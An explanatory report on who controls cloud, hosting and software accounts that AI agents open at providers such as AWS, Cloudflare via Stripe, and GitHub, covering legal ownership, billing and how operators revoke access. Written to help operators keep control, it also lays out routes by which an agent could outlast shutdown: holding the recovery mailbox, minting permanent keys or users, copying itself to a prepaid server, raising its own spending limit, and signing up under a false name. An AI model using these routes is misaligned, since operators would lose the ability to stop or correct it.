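# Who owns the cloud, hosting and software accounts that AI agents open

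## What owning an account means, and why cancelling the card is not enough

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses software tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Many of those tasks require renting something, such as a server to run a website, a domain name for its address, or a database subscription. Customers buy these services through accounts with the companies that sell them, called providers here. An account links a login, a contract, a means of payment and whatever the customer has bought. Until recently, a person had to open each account.

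That changed in 2026. In April, Cloudflare (2026), which hosts and protects websites, announced that agents could open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and get the access token they need to put an application online. The only step that requires a human is accepting the terms of service. In November, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), added a sign-up for coding agents. *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) describes how a single prompt now produces a working account. Days later, *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (Haranas, 2026) reported that agents can also buy programs in AWS's software shop.

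The operator is the person or organization that runs the agent and is responsible for it. An operator can stop an agent from spending by cancelling its card and its API keys, the strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password. But if the agent has already paid for a year of server time, the server will keep running. Whether the operator can switch it off depends on who owns the account, and "owns" can mean several things.

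### Four roles in one account

Someone who rents a server for a hobby signs the contract, holds the password, pays the bill and does the work. An agent can easily split these four roles among different parties.

The customer of record is the person or legal entity that is party to the contract. The AWS customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, defines this as "you or the entity you represent", and anyone who accepts it for a company declares that they have authority to bind the company. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under the account, authorized or not, unless AWS itself has broken the agreement. The customer also cannot transfer the contract to someone else without AWS's written consent. Being the customer of record does not give a company the account's password, so it can be liable for an account it cannot access.

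The account owner is whoever holds the highest-level login and can change the account's credentials, members and recovery details. In an ordinary AWS account, that login is the root user, who signs in with the email address and password from sign-up. The root user has complete access to the account. If the account isn't part of a company-wide group, only the root user can change the sign-in email or close the account.

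The payer is the person or organization whose card, bank account or credit the provider charges. Payers can withdraw their own payment method, but paying does not give them a login. AWS's *Making payments* (2025) describes an arrangement in which one account pays the bills of entire other organizations. Cancelling one card may not stop the charges, because AWS's customer agreement allows AWS to try any other valid payment method on the account. Some accounts have no payer at first, and so no card to cancel. The new AWS sign-up, as Ganglani describes it, starts with $100 of free credit and asks for no card until the user upgrades to a paid plan. The free period can last six months.

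The last role is the day-to-day user, who starts servers, uploads code and deletes things with a login or key that the account owner issued and can withdraw. Most operators have this role in mind for an agent.

The ordinary AWS sign-up form allows the contract, the payment method and the login for one account to belong to different parties. AWS asks first for a root email address and password, then for contact details and acceptance of the agreement, then for a payment method, and last for a phone number to which it sends a code. Suppose an agent enters its operator's company name and card, but gives its own mailbox as the root email address. The contract is then in the operator's name (whether or not a court would hold the operator to it) and AWS can charge the operator's card, but the agent holds the owner's login.

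### Why the mailbox often decides

Providers let owners who lose their password restore their login through a recovery channel, which can be an email address, phone or device. Anyone who controls that channel can request a reset and become the account owner. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot issues with the root user*, resetting a lost root password requires knowing the account's email address and having access to that mailbox. Someone who controls both the root email address and the account's main contact phone can also bypass a second login step, such as a code from a phone app, according to AWS's *Updating the root user email address for a member account*.

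The same rule can lock a company out of an account it believes it owns. AWS (2019) told businesses whose administrator had left that they had to ask that person for the credentials if the account used the administrator's private email address. AWS's support staff could not change the credentials for any reason. AWS has since given companies more central control over accounts they have grouped together, but the difficulty remains for accounts outside such a group. DLT, which resells AWS services, warns that if a customer permanently loses the root mailbox, AWS Support may be unable to verify who they are or let them in. AWS recommends signing up with a shared company address, such as a distribution list, so that the company keeps access when an employee leaves.

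An agent's mailbox may belong to no human. Under AgentMail's *Agent Onboarding*, an agent can sign up without giving any person's email address and get a key and an inbox that can receive mail but not send it. That is enough to receive a verification link or a password reset. If the agent loses the key, AgentMail cannot recover it, and nobody, including the operator, can open the inbox again. Nylas, which sells a similar service, publishes a recipe in which the agent gets a mailbox, uses it to sign up for another company's product, receives the verification email and completes the signup without human help.

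A mailbox alone is not enough to open every account. AWS's ordinary sign-up also requires a phone code. Other sellers ask for less. The express checkout that Haranas describes lets customers in the United States buy selected software without an AWS account, using a card and either an email address or a social login.

### Prepaid and metered services

How long a purchase outlives a cancelled card depends on when the customer pays for it.

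Metered services bill customers after use. Alibaba Cloud measures its pay-as-you-go servers by the second and stops billing once the customer releases them. Cancelling the card will eventually stop a metered server, though perhaps not soon. *Late Payments*, from the cloud host DigitalOcean, describes what happens when the company cannot collect a monthly bill. DigitalOcean tries any other payment method on file. If none works, it blocks the account from creating anything new but leaves existing resources running. Later it suspends the account and powers down the servers, and after that it may delete them. It publishes no timetable for these stages. AWS gives a suspended customer 30 days to settle before it closes the account. During that time the customer cannot delete anything in the account, and support staff cannot do it for them.

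With a prepaid service, no charge can fail until renewal, because the provider already has its money for the whole term. Alibaba Cloud's *Subscription* offers servers for terms of one month to five years, and a server that isn't renewed keeps working for 15 days after it expires. Hosts and software vendors mostly use "cancel" to mean "do not renew". At LumaDock, a host with annual plans, cancelling prevents the next renewal, but the server stays available until the paid period ends unless the customer terminates it earlier. Adobe gives no refund to a subscriber who cancels after 14 days, and the service continues to the end of the contracted term.

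Some purchases fall between the two types. A prepaid server may have metered extras, such as backups or internet traffic, and Alibaba Cloud warns that unpaid charges for these can affect the customer's resources. Cancelling the card might therefore disrupt a prepaid server, but an operator cannot count on that. A customer can also commit to a term and pay in installments. According to AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges*, bills for capacity reserved this way continue until the reservation ends, and closing the account does not automatically cancel AWS Marketplace software subscriptions.

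Card payments happen in two steps. The seller asks for approval of an amount (the authorization) and later collects it (the capture). According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, once a business cancels a virtual card, a card number it can create for one purpose and cancel at will, Stripe declines every new authorization, including those for recurring charges. But captures on authorizations Stripe has already approved "always succeed", so an operator who cancels the card minutes after a purchase will usually still pay for it.

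### An invented example: $1,812 in one morning

The following case is invented, and its prices are round figures. An operator gives an agent a virtual card and asks it to put a small web service online. The agent makes three purchases and pays for each in full:

- a server for 12 months, $1,200;
- a domain name for one year, $12;
- an annual software subscription, $600.

The total is $1,812. Three hours later the operator decides the agent has gone too far and cancels the card and every key it had issued to the agent.

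Cloudzy sells a 12-month server and charges for the whole term at the start. A spending limit would have helped if the operator had set one low enough. For purchases through the Cloudflare arrangement, the payment company Stripe sets a default limit of $100 a month per provider. That limit would have blocked the server and the software subscription but allowed the domain name purchase.

After the cancellation all three purchases still work, whoever owns the accounts. What differs is what the operator can do next.

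| Purchase | If the operator owns the account | If the account depends on the agent's own mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Server, $1,200 | The operator logs in and shuts it down, or locks the agent out and keeps it | It runs for the rest of the year, and the operator has no login and cannot reset the password |
| Domain name, $12 | The operator points it somewhere else or takes it offline | It goes on leading to whatever address the agent last set |
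| Software subscription, $600 | The operator removes the agent's access and uses the rest of the term | It stays open to anyone who has the login |

Even if the operator owns the accounts, cancelling the card did not log the agent out of them. If the agent knew an owner password, the operator has to change it.

In the other case the operator has few good options. It can revoke only the keys it issued itself. Keys the agent created inside the hosting account remain valid, because only someone with sufficient rights in that account can revoke them. The cancelled card does set a time limit, because the renewals will fail in a year. Until then the operator can send the providers proof of payment, and each provider will decide how much weight to give it.

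### Revocable operator control

Revocable operator control is the power to stop or take over a resource at any time, without the agent's cooperation. The operator has this power in the middle column of the table but not in the right-hand one.

Stopping a resource means ending its operation immediately. Switching off automatic renewal does not count, and neither does leaving a metered bill unpaid until the provider cuts off service. Taking over a resource means shutting the agent out and keeping the resource running under the operator's own login. Either power satisfies the definition, but which one the operator prefers may depend on the resource. An operator might happily delete the server in the example, but would probably rather keep the domain name, since customers may already be using the address.

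The condition about cooperation excludes arrangements that depend on the agent's help. AgentMail lets a person claim an agent's inbox by pasting in the inbox's key, which the person gets from the agent. The claim fails if the agent has crashed, has lost the key or does not hand it over. An operator who keeps a copy of the key where the agent cannot alter it is in a much better position.

Meeting the definition does not guarantee a refund. Cloudzy does not refund unused days when a customer deletes a prepaid server early, whereas Alibaba Cloud calculates a partial refund from the time used. An operator could lose all $1,812 and still have full control, if it can shut down everything the money bought. Conversely, a seller might refund the $600 for the software while the server keeps running and the operator cannot shut it down. That refund can reach the operator even after it has cancelled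 the card.

### What this means for shutting an agent down

The server matters most of the three purchases because it can run the agent itself. An agent's software is an ordinary program that sends requests to a language model and acts on the replies. If the agent has copied that program to the server, along with its notes and the passwords it has collected, the copy can run without the operator's machines. It still needs a model, so once the operator has cancelled the keys it issued, the copy must either use a key from another account or run a model on the server itself, which at $100 a month could handle only a modest one.

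This can happen even if the agent has no intent to survive. If an agent sets up a nightly job, as a careful engineer might, the server will keep running it after the operator believes everything is off. The job may send emails, change files or run up charges elsewhere. The provider could intervene. AWS, for example, reserves the right to suspend an account whose use poses a security risk or could be fraudulent. But the provider first has to learn that something is wrong and then agree to act. The operator can shut the server down itself only if it can get into the account.

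## Who becomes the customer when an agent accepts the terms of service

The customer of record owes the fees for an account even if it cannot log in. When an agent clicks "I accept", a court would look at the terms of service and general contract law to decide who the customer is.

### What providers require of whoever signs up

The AWS customer agreement takes effect when someone clicks to accept it or first uses a service, whichever comes first. Whoever accepts it promises that they can lawfully enter into contracts, which a minor, for example, may not be able to do. These clauses don't require a human to do the clicking. AWS limits customers to one account per email address, unless the terms for a particular service allow more, but an agent that can create mailboxes could open many accounts without breaking that rule.

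AWS customers are responsible, with few exceptions, for "all activities" under their accounts, whatever carries them out. AWS also treats customers as having taken any action that they permit or help "any person or entity" to take. A lawyer could argue that this second clause doesn't cover AI agents, because a program is neither a person nor an entity, but the argument would achieve little because the first clause would still apply.

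More importantly, both clauses bind only someone who is already a customer. If an agent uses a company's existing AWS account to rent a server nobody asked for, the company owes the money. But if the agent opens a new account nobody asked for, AWS first has to show that the company agreed to the contract, and it cannot use a clause of that contract to prove this.

As of April 2026, Google Cloud's terms are a contract with "the entity or person agreeing to these terms". As at AWS, anyone who accepts for a company declares that they have authority to do so. The customer is responsible for any use of the account, for the security of its passwords and keys, and for the information it gave when signing up. If an agent fills in the sign-up form, the customer is therefore responsible for any information the agent made up.

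Some providers put less of the risk on the customer. Under the *Terms and Conditions* of Informaten, a smaller provider, customers are responsible for what happens through their accounts, keys and tokens only to the extent that they enabled the use or failed to protect the credentials. A customer could therefore avoid paying for an intruder's use if the intruder got in through no fault of the customer's, but an operator that gave its agent the key could not avoid paying for the agent's use, because it enabled that use.

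GitHub, where programmers store and share code, is much stricter about who may sign up. Its terms, in force since April 27, 2026, require a human to create every account and prohibit accounts registered by bots or other automated methods. But an individual human may set up a "machine account" for a program to use. That person must accept the terms on the account's behalf, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. Several people may direct a machine account, but its owner remains responsible. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one.

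GitHub also defines "you" to cover any person, company or organization that uses the account or "directs the use of the Account". GitHub could therefore consider an operator whose agent registered without permission to be a party to the terms, even though the sign-up broke them.

### How a program can make a contract

American law dealt with contracts made by software long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. An online shop's ordering system is one example. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract for the parties using them, even if no individual knew what the programs did or read the resulting terms. An electronic agent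 can also form a contract with an individual.

Under section 14, a contract can be formed even if no human saw the terms, but that section doesn't identify the party to the contract. Section 9 addresses that question by attributing an electronic signature to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the official comments count the actions of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. The provider may prove the connection in any manner, so server logs, a card number or a company email address could all serve as evidence.

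The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves other law to determine when an action is attributable to that person.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed the gap with its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislatures that has no force until a country enacts it. It allows the parties to agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. Under an optional article, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

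### Why the agent itself cannot be the customer

A party to a contract must have legal personhood, the ability to hold rights, owe debts, and sue and be sued. Humans and companies have it, but software does not. An AI agent is also not an "agent" in the legal sense, which means a person who acts for another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

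Several states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho barred personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of "person" in 2023, and Utah prohibited its government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person in 2024. A 2025 Ohio bill, House Bill 469, would go further by barring AI systems from owning or holding title to anything, including financial accounts and digital assets. Any property associated with an AI system would belong to the people or organizations responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. When a business rents an agent from a software vendor, the developer, deployer and operator may not all be the same company.

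A limited liability company may offer a way around these rules. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2015) argued that a person could set up such a company, write into its operating agreement that it must follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. Other scholars dispute whether courts would tolerate a company with no members. Even if they did, the company would be the customer of record, and the program would make its decisions.

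### When the operator asked for the account

In the previous section's invented example, an agent spent $1,200 on a year of server time. Suppose it bought the time through a new account, which it opened in the United States on its operator's instructions.

The contract then binds the operator, even if nobody there read the terms, so the operator owes the $1,200 and any metered extras, such as traffic. The agent's sophistication doesn't matter, because a simple script filling in the same form would have the same effect.

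The provider may still close the account. AWS can end its agreement with any customer, for any reason, with 30 days' notice. At GitHub, an account that an agent registered by itself would break the rules from its first day, even if the operator had clearly authorized it, because an operator cannot waive the provider's ban. A provider with such a ban might even argue that it has no contract because it never offered one to a program, but that would be hard to argue after it had taken the money and supplied the service.

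### When the agent went beyond its instructions

Suppose the operator told the agent to compare prices and buy nothing, but the agent opened an account in the operator's name and paid with a card it held for another task.

If a court treats the agent as a tool, the operator probably still owes the $1,200. According to the *Restatement*, a program that malfunctions in ways its user did not foresee has the same legal consequences for the user as any other faulty tool. The seller saw an ordinary order at the list price and could not have known that the agent had been told to buy nothing. UNCITRAL's exception for surprises would not help the operator here, though it might if the agent had ordered 400 servers for a hobby website.

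A court could instead apply the rules for human employees. An employee's purchase binds the company if the company authorized it, or if the company's own conduct led the seller to reasonably believe that it had. The operator authorized nothing here, so the seller would have to rely on the operator's conduct, such as giving the agent a working payment card.

Neither approach is settled for AI agents. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what agents do. The closest well-known precedent may be *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court looked at what the programmer knew when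 writing the software and held that the exchange had broken its contract. That method suits programs that follow fixed rules, but a language model can choose steps that nobody wrote down, which leaves a court with no programmer's decision to examine.

For an ordinary purchase, the tool approach seems more likely to prevail, because the operator chose the agent and could have put a limit on the agent's card, while the seller could do nothing to prevent the mistake. An operator can also become liable afterwards if it discovers the server and starts using it, since a court may find that it has adopted the contract.

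To get into the account, the operator has to convince the provider that it is the customer, which contradicts the claim it needs to avoid the bill, that it never became the customer. An operator that cares more about stopping the server than about $1,200 should probably accept the debt.

The provider may also suspend the account if the operator reports a purchase it never wanted. Such a report gives AWS a reason to suspend for possible fraud, which it can do as soon as it gives notice. Google Cloud can suspend immediately if it suspects unauthorized access by a third party, though it is debatable whether a customer's own agent counts as one.

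### When the agent gave a false name

Finally, the agent may have entered the name of a person or company that doesn't exist. The contract cannot bind either the invented customer or the agent. A human who signs under an invented name is generally bound by the signature, and by the same reasoning the contract would generally bind the operator, because the agent was its instrument. If the operator had told the agent to open an account, the false name alone would not release the operator from the debt. If the operator had not, it could raise the same objections as in the previous case.

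The provider would first have to find the operator. If the server is prepaid, the provider may have little reason to try, because it already has the $1,200. It will look harder if the card payment fails or someone complains of an attack from the server. If the name on the account belongs to a real person unconnected to the operator, that person did not sign and owes nothing, but may receive the complaints.

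A false name gives most providers grounds to close an account. Under AWS's terms, it could count as a sign of fraud, and AWS may terminate the agreement immediately if the problem cannot be remedied. GitHub, however, requires only a valid email address for an individual's free account and makes the real name optional. An agent that registered under a pseudonym would break GitHub's ban on bots, but leaving out a real name would not by itself break its rules.

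The false name mainly makes recovery harder for the operator, which may owe the money even though the provider's records show no connection between it and the account.

### Permission from the user and permission from the platform

A provider can also object to an agent that works inside an account its user properly owns. The leading American dispute over this is between Amazon, as a retailer, and the AI company Perplexity.

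According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature bought goods for subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected in November 2024. Perplexity's later web browser, Comet, has an assistant that shops in the user's own Amazon account. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and identify its agents, as Amazon's conditions of use require.

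Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge found Amazon likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on August 4.

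The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. In a passage that McCarthy quotes, they called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Their reasoning also depended on how Comet works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The result might be different for an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts a website directly, as many cloud-based agents do.

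The ruling addresses only whether Amazon was likely to win under the hacking laws. It left contract claims open, and a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks what this means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon could pursue them under a range of legal theories.

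Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). It then turned to its contracts. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of September 21 that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and users saw a notice that access by an unauthorized agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, though Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see passwords.

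The same could happen with a cloud account. Even if the operator opened the account itself, holds the root login and let the agent use it, a provider whose terms exclude agents could suspend the account for breach of contract. The operator would then lose access to prepaid services it had the right to control.

### What the contract gives a locked-out operator

In all three sign-up cases, the operator is the party most likely to owe the money. The agent's mailbox would matter much less if being the customer also entitled the operator to the owner login, but the terms offer only limited support for that.

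Google Cloud's terms give the best support to an operator seeking access to an account its agent opened. They provide that the customer will have access, where applicable, to the administrative console through which it manages its services. GitHub similarly promises users "ultimate administrative control" over their personal accounts. An operator could cite either clause, but the provider would still have to decide whether the operator is the customer, and the only name and mailbox on file may be the agent's.

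AWS offers less. A customer may end the agreement at any time, but must give notice and close the account, which requires the root login if the account is outside a company-wide group. An operator locked out of such an account therefore cannot end the agreement. AWS also requires customers to cut off any user who causes a breach as soon as they learn of the breach, which is difficult without a login.

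AWS may send notices to the email address on the account, and it treats the customer as having received them when it sends them, "whether or not you actually receive the email". If the address is the agent's, AWS could send notice of a suspension without the operator ever learning of it. A customer, by contrast, has to give AWS formal notice by fax, personal delivery, courier or registered mail.

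An operator that AWS doesn't recognize as the customer is in an even weaker position. The agreement gives outsiders no rights, and AWS promises not to disclose a customer's content to third parties unless the law or a binding order requires it. An operator that can prove it is the customer could seek such an order. In the United States this normally means arbitration, a private alternative to court, which begins with a letter to AWS's registered agent. Arbitrators can award money or order a party to act, but a one-year server could run for much of its term before they decided.

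Suspension may be quicker, and it would stop the server without anyone finding the password. But the provider decides whether to suspend, so this isn't revocable operator control. AWS may also bill for the period of suspension. If it then terminates the agreement for cause, its usual promise to leave the customer's content in place for 30 days doesn't apply.

### Should providers accept agents at all?

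GitHub's rule that a human must accept the terms gives the provider someone to contact, ban or sue. If an employee falsely claims authority to sign for a company, the provider may be able to recover its losses from the employee. When a program makes the same claim, the provider can pursue only the operator, which may deny responsibility. The rule also makes it harder to register accounts in bulk for spam or free credit. It can protect operators too, because an agent that follows it must ask a person before opening an account.

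A person who signs up for an account on an agent's behalf may not keep control of it. GitHub requires the person who sets up a machine account to provide a valid email address but does not specify whose. If that person enters the agent's mailbox, the agent controls password resets, even though the person is formally responsible for the account.

Bans also give companies a reason to hide the agents they make. Amazon objected to Comet partly because it looked like an ordinary browser. If providers let agents register openly and name their operators, they could limit spending and would know whom to call. Cloudflare's arrangement partly does this, since the agent opens the account but a person accepts the terms. The public also has an interest in useful agents. According to MediaPost, the Ninth Circuit wrote that barring Perplexity would leave shoppers with fewer options and needlessly hold back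 a young technology.

The law of personhood would have to change for an agent itself to become the customer, but not for it to fill in the form for a named operator. Supporters of the change could point to companies, which own property and pay their debts separately from their shareholders. An agent with its own funds could do the same, and a provider would know whose funds to claim against. But operators could use agents that have no money to escape debts and claims for damage.

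Making the agent the legal customer would also weaken the operator's control. At present, an operator whose agent bought a server can at least argue that the server belongs to the operator. If the agent were the customer, the operator would have to ask the provider to shut down someone else's server.

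## Accounts opened on an identity the operator already holds

An operator has a much stronger claim to an account if the provider already knew the operator when the agent opened it. Two systems from 2026 are built this way. The agent relies on a login that a person already has, and the provider ties the new account to the email address behind that login. The first uses the person's Stripe login to open accounts at Cloudflare and dozens of other providers. The second, AWS's new sign-up, accepts a login from Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon.

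In May, when only the first was in use, InfoQ (2026) noted that no other major cloud provider offered anything similar, and that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure still required a person to create each account. AWS had its own version by November.

### How an agent opens a Cloudflare account through Stripe

Stripe Projects is a command-line tool for people and agents that runs on a protocol Stripe and Cloudflare designed together. A person installs the tool, signs in to Stripe and starts a project. The agent can then run commands itself. Cloudflare describes a purchase as having three stages.

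The first is discovery, in which the agent requests a machine-readable catalog of services and picks what it needs, such as a domain name from Cloudflare. The user doesn't have to choose the provider or even have heard of it.

The next step is authorization, in which Stripe vouches to Cloudflare for the identity of the signed-in user. If Cloudflare has no account for that user's email address, it creates one immediately. If it already has one, the user sees a consent page based on OAuth, a standard that lets people give one service access to their account at another without sharing a password. In both cases, Cloudflare returns credentials to the Stripe tool, and the agent can use them.

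For payment, Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that stands in for the user's card, so the agent never sees the card number. The default limit of $100 a month per provider applies to these payments.

Cloudflare says a human must accept its terms of service, but the software doesn't seem to enforce this. Stripe's manual lists an option that accepts a provider's terms "without prompting" and another that answers confirmation prompts automatically, both for use by scripts and agents. An agent that used the first option would probably still bind its operator to those terms.

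Signing in to Stripe is a firmer barrier, because Stripe instructs agents to stop if a browser window opens for it and wait until the user has finished. But Stripe recommends that users sign in, connect provider accounts and add a payment method before the agent starts, so that no browser windows interrupt it. Stripe also instructs agents not to send users to sign up by hand for anything in the catalog, which by November covered more than 60 providers.

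### How an agent opens an AWS account

In August 2026 AWS announced that it was introducing its new sign-up to "a limited number of customers". On November 24 Rohini Gaonkar, a developer advocate at AWS, published "I Let Claude Code Create My AWS Account", about using Anthropic's coding agent to open an account. By then AWS's *Getting started* presented the new sign-up as one of two ordinary ways to join.

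According to Ganglani, Gaonkar's agent started the sign-up through AWS's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models use outside tools. AWS created the account and gave temporary credentials directly to the agent, which could then begin deploying. Ganglani counts one human approval in the process.

People still seem to be involved in parts of AWS's browser sign-up. According to the instructions AWS had published by September, the user signs in with Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon, enters a name, and types in a code that AWS sends to the email address behind that login. The user then sets a password and gives contact details. The instructions don't include the phone code that the ordinary sign-up requires. AWS may ask for a payment method, on which it places a temporary $1 hold. It puts customers who don't qualify for the free plan straight onto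 the paid one.

A person already signed in to Google may have little to do beyond confirming and typing to open an account. An agent that controls a browser and can read the mailbox could in principle do the same, although Google and the other providers may block automated logins. The documented steps check that the user controls a login and a mailbox, but not that the user is human or is the operator.

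Unlike a traditional AWS account, the result has no root user, Ganglani reports. The customer gets a "project", which contains one AWS account and settings for sharing it. All of a customer's projects form an organization, a grouping under one administrator. AWS manages the organization's policies and decides what permissions human users have, according to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*, whereas companies that run their own AWS organizations write their own rules. The owner handles passwords, billing and closure on a page called AWS Settings.

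AWS also restricts what these customers can buy. They cannot use Savings Plans, which give a discount in return for a long-term spending commitment, or Capacity Blocks, which are advance reservations of computing capacity. On AWS Marketplace, they can get free products and AI models but not paid software. These exclusions remove several ways for an agent to commit its operator for months or years. But customers can still register domain names through Route 53, and they can switch on AWS's advanced features later to get the excluded products.

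### Who holds the four roles at the start

| Role | Cloudflare account opened through Stripe | AWS account opened through the new sign-up |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of record | The Stripe user, or the company that user represents | The person signing up, or the company that person represents |
| Account owner | Whoever controls the email address of the Stripe login | Whoever controls the Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login and its email address |
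| Payer | Whoever's payment method is saved at Stripe (nobody, for free services) | Usually nobody until the customer upgrades to a paid plan |
| Day-to-day user | The agent, with an API token | The agent, with credentials that last 12 hours |

If the operator signed in with its own email address, it holds every role except the last. Stripe advertises that Projects creates resources "in accounts you own", and this is accurate for such an operator.

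An operator that already had a Cloudflare account is in the best position, because the agent's purchases go into an account whose password the operator knows. But the agent then has credentials for an account that may also hold the operator's live websites. A new account contains nothing else of value, but the operator may never have logged in to it. Stripe's tool has a command that opens a provider's control panel in the browser, and a password reset should also work because the account is registered under the operator's email address.

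### Taking access back through Stripe

To stop an agent, an operator first has to know what the agent bought. Stripe's tool can list every project on a Stripe account, the providers and resources in each project, and the spending by provider. The operator can then delete a resource, replace its credentials or disconnect the provider.

Disconnecting is the weakest of these options, though it looks the most thorough. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide for companies that build on the same system, says that disconnecting a provider only removes the connection Stripe has stored. The resources keep running, and the provider may not cancel the token it issued. An operator that disconnected Cloudflare would lose the convenient controls, while the agent might still have a working token. It would be safer to delete unwanted resources and replace the credentials of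 the others, then log in to Cloudflare directly to check which tokens still work, and disconnect last.

Deleting a resource doesn't necessarily invalidate its old credentials either, and Stripe advises checking with the provider. If a request to replace credentials comes back marked "pending", platforms using the preview version have no reliable way to find out later whether it succeeded.

Only the provider can make an agent's keys useless. Stripe's tool saves working keys, unencrypted, in a file in the project folder and leaves them there when the user deletes the service. The agent could have copied that file anywhere, so clearing its computer may leave working copies elsewhere.

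Withdrawing the payment method stops some future charges. Stripe's agreement with participating providers (Stripe, 2026) forbids them to use revoked payment tokens. But providers may bill a customer outside Stripe for later business that arises from their own relationship with that customer. If the agent has saved a second card directly with the provider, revoking Stripe's token would not remove that card.

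The agent can also connect new providers, upgrade to more expensive plans and delete services, because it types the same commands as the user. The manual includes a command that sets a new spending limit without any prompts and mentions no separate approval for it, so an agent with access to the signed-in tool could presumably raise its own limit. None of the commands in the manual changes the email address or password of the Stripe login, so the operator would still own the accounts.

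Since launch, Stripe has added separate sets of credentials for development and for the live product, according to Banna in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. Agents use the development set by default, so an agent that goes "off-script" shouldn't affect the live product. This helps against accidents, but a single command switches from one set to the other, and the manual doesn't reserve that command for humans.

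Stripe is stricter with companies that build on its system. It tells them never to let a coding agent call the system directly, and says they should get fresh approval from an authorized user before creating or deleting a resource or raising a spending limit. An operator using the command-line tool would have to set up equivalent safeguards itself, for instance by making the agent ask before running any command that spends money.

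### Taking access back at AWS

An agent's AWS credentials last 12 hours, but a single command renews them, according to AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool*. The command opens a browser window, but the user doesn't need to do anything in it. After 90 days, someone has to grant access in the browser again. An operator that forgets about an agent could therefore leave it with access for three months.

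The owner can act sooner by ending all sessions in AWS Settings, changing the password or closing the project. Credentials that AWS has already issued might keep working until they expire, so an operator in a hurry should probably close the project, which closes the AWS account inside it.

Anything the agent has built may also have its own access. By default, every application in a project can reach all of that project's resources, so a program the agent deployed on Monday can still read the database on Friday, even if nobody has renewed the agent's credentials since. AWS also lets customers create additional users within an account and give them permanent keys, though it recommends doing this only when necessary. If the agent's credentials are broad enough to create such a user, the agent can keep its access past the 12-hour limit. An operator that wants to keep the project therefore has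 to check for extra users and unfamiliar programs after removing the agent.

The credentials work with AWS's programming tools, but the owner manages their email address and password through a browser, in AWS Settings. An agent with only the credentials should therefore be unable to take over ownership. An agent that also controls the operator's browser is much more dangerous, because it may be able to open AWS Settings as the owner and change the email address. Unlike ordinary AWS accounts, these accounts don't let the owner name alternate contacts, so a warning from AWS might reach only the address that the agent has just changed.

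It would be safer for the operator to keep the owner login from the agent and give the agent its own login as a collaborator. Project owners can invite collaborators, and AWS lets people connect coding agents to projects that others have shared with them. The agent could then use everything in the project, but AWS lets only the owner manage the spending limit. The operator could also remove the agent at any time. Giving each agent a separate project would limit the damage further, because by default the resources in one project cannot reach those in another.

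### When the login belongs to the agent

In the cases so far, the vouched-for email address has belonged to the operator, but neither system depends on that. If an operator gives its agent a mailbox and someone uses that address for the Stripe login, perhaps to keep the agent's mail out of a busy inbox, Stripe vouches for the agent's address. Cloudflare and every other provider the agent chooses from the catalog then open accounts for that address. The operator may have supplied the card and may well owe the money, but the agent can reset the passwords. One wrong address at the Stripe login affects all of these accounts, whereas a wrong address entered when an agent signs up by hand affects only one.

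The same thing can happen at AWS if a person registers a GitHub machine account with the agent's email address. AWS sends its verification code to the address on the GitHub account used to log in, so the machine account could become the owner of an AWS account without breaking GitHub's ban on automated registration. AWS's free plan usually requires no card, so AWS might have no record that leads to the operator.

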